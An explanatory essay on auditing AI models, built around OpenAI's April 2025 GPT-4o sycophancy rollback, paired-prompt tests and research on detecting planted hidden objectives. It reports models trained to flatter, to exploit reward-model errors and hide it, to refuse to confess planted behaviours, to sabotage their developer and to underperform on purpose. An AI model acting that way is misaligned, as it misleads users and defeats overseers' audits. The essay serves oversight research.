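OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called this explanation "relatively thin" but was delighted with the much longer one that followed on 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). In the second explanation, OpenAI listed several changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these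 changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI called this an "early assessment", and each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. To see how this can happen, take a hypothetical case in which the original reward scores a frank answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and three changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.08. The frank answer stays ahead with any one or two of the changes, but with all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04. Removing any one change would put the frank answer back in front, so someone who tested by removing one change at a time would blame all three.

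Retellings have simplified this case, much as they did the story of the angry emoji. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI attributed the flattery to too much training on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its fuller account, OpenAI gave the ratings as one example among changes that "may have played a part". The ratings are a plausible cause, since people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, but OpenAI hasn't published a test in which it retrained the model without them. The evidence about what caused the flattery is therefore weaker than Facebook's evidence about reshares, which came from experiments.

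OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before the launch, and they seemed to like it. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how people used the model. So OpenAI was partly checking the update with the same kind of rating it had just added to the training, and a model that had learned to win approval could be expected to do well. Facebook made a similar mistake when it judged its feed by the engagement the feed was built to increase.

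There is no sign that OpenAI wanted flattery. The Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages it. But OpenAI launched the model because its metrics were good, even though some expert testers had said it "felt" slightly off. The company did not test for flattery before launch, which is probably also why it had no figure to publish afterwards.

### A paired-prompt test

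An auditor can measure one kind of flattery by changing only the user's stated opinion. For example, one prompt could read, "I think tomatoes need more water than cucumbers. Do they, yes or no?" A second could change only "I think" to "I don't think." If the answers differ more than chance would explain, the stated opinion must be the reason, because nothing else changed.

Suppose an auditor does this with many questions and gets these invented results:

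| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "yes" when the user thinks yes | 52% | 58% |
| Answers "yes" when the user thinks no | 52% | 48% |
| Agrees with the user, on average | 50% | 55% |

The old version ignores the user's opinion. It agrees with 52% of the users who think yes and 48% of those who think no, which averages 50%. This average is always 50% for a model that ignores opinions, however often it says yes and whether or not it is right. In general:

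agreement = 50% + half the gap between the first two rows

A rise from 50% to 55% in agreement with the stated opinion means that stating the opposite opinion now changes the proportion of "yes" answers by ten percentage points. The auditor can measure this without knowing the correct answer to the question, such as how much water a tomato needs.

The auditor must test both versions under the same conditions. Each prompt should start a new conversation with the memory feature turned off, since OpenAI found that memory sometimes made flattery worse. The auditor should test the product people use, with its system prompt. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know what opinion the user gave. Most importantly, the auditor must test the old version before the company withdraws it. Running the same test every week and keeping the dated answers would have given outsiders the baseline they lacked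 in April 2025.

The test measures the direction and size of an effect but not its cause. It would also miss much of what went wrong with GPT-4o. A model might stick to its answer about tomatoes and still tell a user to quit a job on impulse. To detect this, an auditor needs other pairs, such as the same business plan presented as the user's own and as a stranger's.

### How many answers the test needs

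The sample-size formula for holdout groups also works here, with the same 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the 5% significance level. For agreement rates, an auditor needs about

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

answers from each version, where p is the agreement rate. (The earlier formula rounded 15.7 up to 16.) For a rise from 50% to 55%, p(1 − p) is about 0.25 and d is 0.05, which gives 15.7 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 1,570. A rise from 50% to 75% would need only about 60. So a few dozen careful comparisons could have confirmed a very large change in GPT-4o, but a five-point change would need an organised audit.

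These 1,570 answers have to be independent. Asking one question 1,570 times would measure the model's behaviour on that question precisely but reveal little about its behaviour on any other. If an auditor asks 100 questions 16 times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,600 answers contain about as much information as 1,600 / (1 + 15 × 0.3) = 291 independent ones. It is better to write 1,570 different questions and toss a coin to decide which opinion the user states in each. Giving both versions the same questions also helps, because neither gets an easier set.

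An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may test many behaviours at once. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if nothing has changed. Any test that gives a surprising result therefore needs repeating with new questions.

### Finding a planted objective

A paired-prompt test needs a hypothesis, and an auditor may not have one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could discover an objective they knew nothing about, and how much their access mattered.

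The researchers planted the objective in stages. They first trained a model on documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. These programs supposedly overrated quirks such as recommending bottled water too often. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the errors and to conceal what it was doing. The model also began to exploit errors that it had only read about and had never been rewarded for exploiting. It had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from whatever rated it, not just a list of habits.

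Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its training data and its weights (the numbers that determine how it works, not the weights in a ranking formula), and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model queries and did not find it. The successful methods included searching the training data and prompting the model in unusual ways. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

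This is the most direct comparison of access levels, but only one team had restricted access, and its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. The training data also made the task easier because it contained documents that described the errors. A company that accidentally rewards flattery is unlikely to have training data that describes the mistake.

### Automated auditors

Human auditors can attempt such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025) replaced them with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. A single run found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Searching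 the data and examining the internals were both key. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, including deference to users, flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

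| What the agent could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus answers that began with words chosen by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus messages the model wrote in the user's role, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus continuations of raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
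| Chat, plus a tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked without the weights but required more than a chat window, because the auditor had to control the form in which text reached the model. "Query access" can therefore mean different things, and an agreement should specify which kind the auditor will get.

Tools that used the weights helped on some models. Only 1 of 16 chat-only audits found one model's bias against AI regulation, compared with 8 of 16 when the agent had a sparse autoencoder. On models with the more thorough training against confession, these tools lowered the success rate by three or four points on average. On the hardest group of models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points over plain chat.

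Training data mattered a great deal in Marks and colleagues' earlier game, but neither the chat-only agent nor the tools in the table gave access to it, which may be why these results seem to contradict theirs. The agent, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, also used its tools badly. In two-thirds of the audits where it had the option of continuing raw text without a helper model, it never tried it. Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may narrow the gap between tools. So AuditBench shows that having a model's weights doesn't guarantee a successful audit, but it doesn't show that weights are useless to a skilled auditor.

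The agent found deference to users in 17 of 64 audits with chat alone and in 41 of 64 when it could read the other auditor's multi-turn conversations. An auditor using paired prompts should therefore test whether a model gives way after the user repeats an opinion, as well as when the user first states it. Another planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. A pair of prompts that differed only in the user's employer would expose this, but only if the auditor thought to try it. The agent thought to try it in most audits once it had seen the model, writing in the user's role, invent users who worked at Anthropic.

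AuditBench scored audits generously, counting one as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. In a real audit there is no known answer to check the guesses against, so a regulator might receive ten accusations with no way of telling which to believe. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

An auditor needs to avoid false alarms too. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a person and an automated auditor on five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage Anthropic. The auditors identified all three and cleared the other two. This is encouraging, but an auditor who wrongly accused half of all innocent models would still have a one-in-four chance of clearing both. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Sheshadri and colleagues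 describe another game in which models did hide something. Auditors had to find the models that were deliberately underperforming, and query access was not enough.

### What each form of access would have shown about GPT-4o

The April update is a useful case for comparing the kinds of access an auditor might ask for.

| Access | What an auditor could have learned | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
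| Queries | That the new version agreed with users more, and by how much, if the auditor had also tested the old one | Which change was responsible |
| Weights of both versions | The same, even after the rollback, and perhaps signs of flattery in the internal activity | Which reward produced the difference |
| Training data and reward records | That OpenAI had added a reward for thumbs-up ratings, and what happens if it retrains the model without it | Whether staff expected flattery |
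| Staff and documents | That testers had doubts, and why the company launched anyway | The size of the effect, unless staff had measured it |

The experiment in the third row comes closest to identifying the mechanism, but it is expensive. Facebook could change a weight for 1% of its users and look at the results, but a language model developer has to train another version of the model for each reward it wants to remove. If several changes acted together, the developer also has to train versions that leave out different combinations of them.

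Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, allow an easier test. An auditor can give the same paired prompts to each checkpoint and see when flattery began to increase. If the increase started soon after the developers added a new reward, that reward is a likely cause. This applies the method of dating a ranking change to the training process, and like that method, it can't separate the effects of several changes made at once.

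Companies have begun to grant some of this access. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can query its checkpoints. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company. One of their questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. This is a question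 about mechanism, and nobody could answer it by talking to the finished model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the promise, though he praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot. The fourth group, Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which he thinks looks more like contract work than an independent audit.

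### Security and secrecy

Language model developers have better reasons for secrecy than Facebook had for hiding its ranking weights. Someone who learns that a comment is worth 30 points can write posts that attract comments, but a thief with a model's weights can run the whole model and try to remove its safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information could help malicious actors and that details of the company's training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions.

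The risk of theft justifies making auditors work on the company's premises and machines, which OpenAI's pilot also requires, but it is a poor reason to stop them from examining the model. The conflict over what auditors may publish is harder to resolve.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence redaction can remove from a published assessment. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern in a report about how much AI is speeding up research. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the existence of redactions and describe which findings depended on them. But readers have to take the conclusions largely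 on trust, and METR found much of the redacted evidence open to more than one interpretation. In METR's report on the four companies earlier in the year, redactions hardly affected the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are more specific. OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This protects the company from having a stray remark treated as its official view, which was a problem with the Facebook leak. The same rule would also have kept some useful evidence from the public. If a Facebook employee had mentioned to an evaluator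 that demotions weren't working, the evaluator would have needed either Facebook's confirmation or the data to prove it.

A better compromise would be to show the full evidence to a second group of evaluators or a regulator, who could publish whether they agreed with the first. This would protect the company's secrets, and the public would no longer depend on a single team's judgment.

### Published statements of intended behaviour

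Some developers now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Auditors can treat these documents as lists of claims to test. The documents also partly make up for the lack of a baseline like the newest-first feed, because auditors can compare a model's behavior with what its developer said it would do.

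Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building audits around attempts to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. An auditor then has to specify what test result would prove a general claim wrong. For example, the Model Spec discourages flattery, so a model that follows it shouldn't agree with users much more than 50% of the time in the paired-prompt test. The auditor and the developer would have to set the exact limit in advance. GPT-4o almost certainly failed this part of the Model Spec in April 2025, since OpenAI admitted it, but nobody had set a limit that would have stopped the launch.

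Auditors cannot test whether a model follows the document by asking it. The AuditBench models rarely disclosed their hidden behaviours, and a model that has learned its developer's principles can repeat them without acting on them.

These documents also don't show what training rewarded. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly favoured the preferences of whatever graded them over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. A developer can therefore publish a sincere statement and train a model that departs from it. If an auditor finds such a departure, the statement is evidence that the developer didn't intend it, at least until someone tells the developer about the problem and nothing changes. The auditor should also keep a dated copy of the document, because a developer can change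 the document as easily as the model.

### Audits required by law

Most of the access described so far is voluntary. Illinois will be the first American state to require audits. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must hire an independent auditor every year starting on 1 January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that California and New York also require large developers to disclose safety information, but not to hire auditors.

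According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the act requires developers to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents they have published. Developers may impose security and confidentiality rules, but an auditor could still see material that outsiders have previously obtained only through leaks or private agreements.

The audit has a much narrower purpose, which is to check whether the developer substantially complied with the act's requirements for its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages serious risks. It isn't meant to find out what a model's training rewarded. A developer could follow its framework perfectly and still release a model that flatters everyone. In April 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, so a compliance audit might well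 have passed the GPT-4o update. An annual audit could also have missed the update, since OpenAI withdrew it within a week.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines federal-style legislation for the most advanced AI, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace of development. Embedded evaluators would suit auditing a language model better than an annual visit because they could test each version before it disappears, follow a reward from the decision to add it through to its effects, and compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in the company's everyday work.

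Amodei runs one of the companies that the law would cover, and Anthropic already uses embedded evaluators, so the requirement would burden it less than a rival that has none. This advantage isn't a reason to reject the requirement, because a legal duty would also stop Anthropic from ending the evaluators' access when it became inconvenient. But the evaluators' independence would depend on who chose and paid them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Yet it also says that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, and that Accenture will itself evaluate Anthropic's models. It acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators and no standard for what they should see or how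 they should report it.
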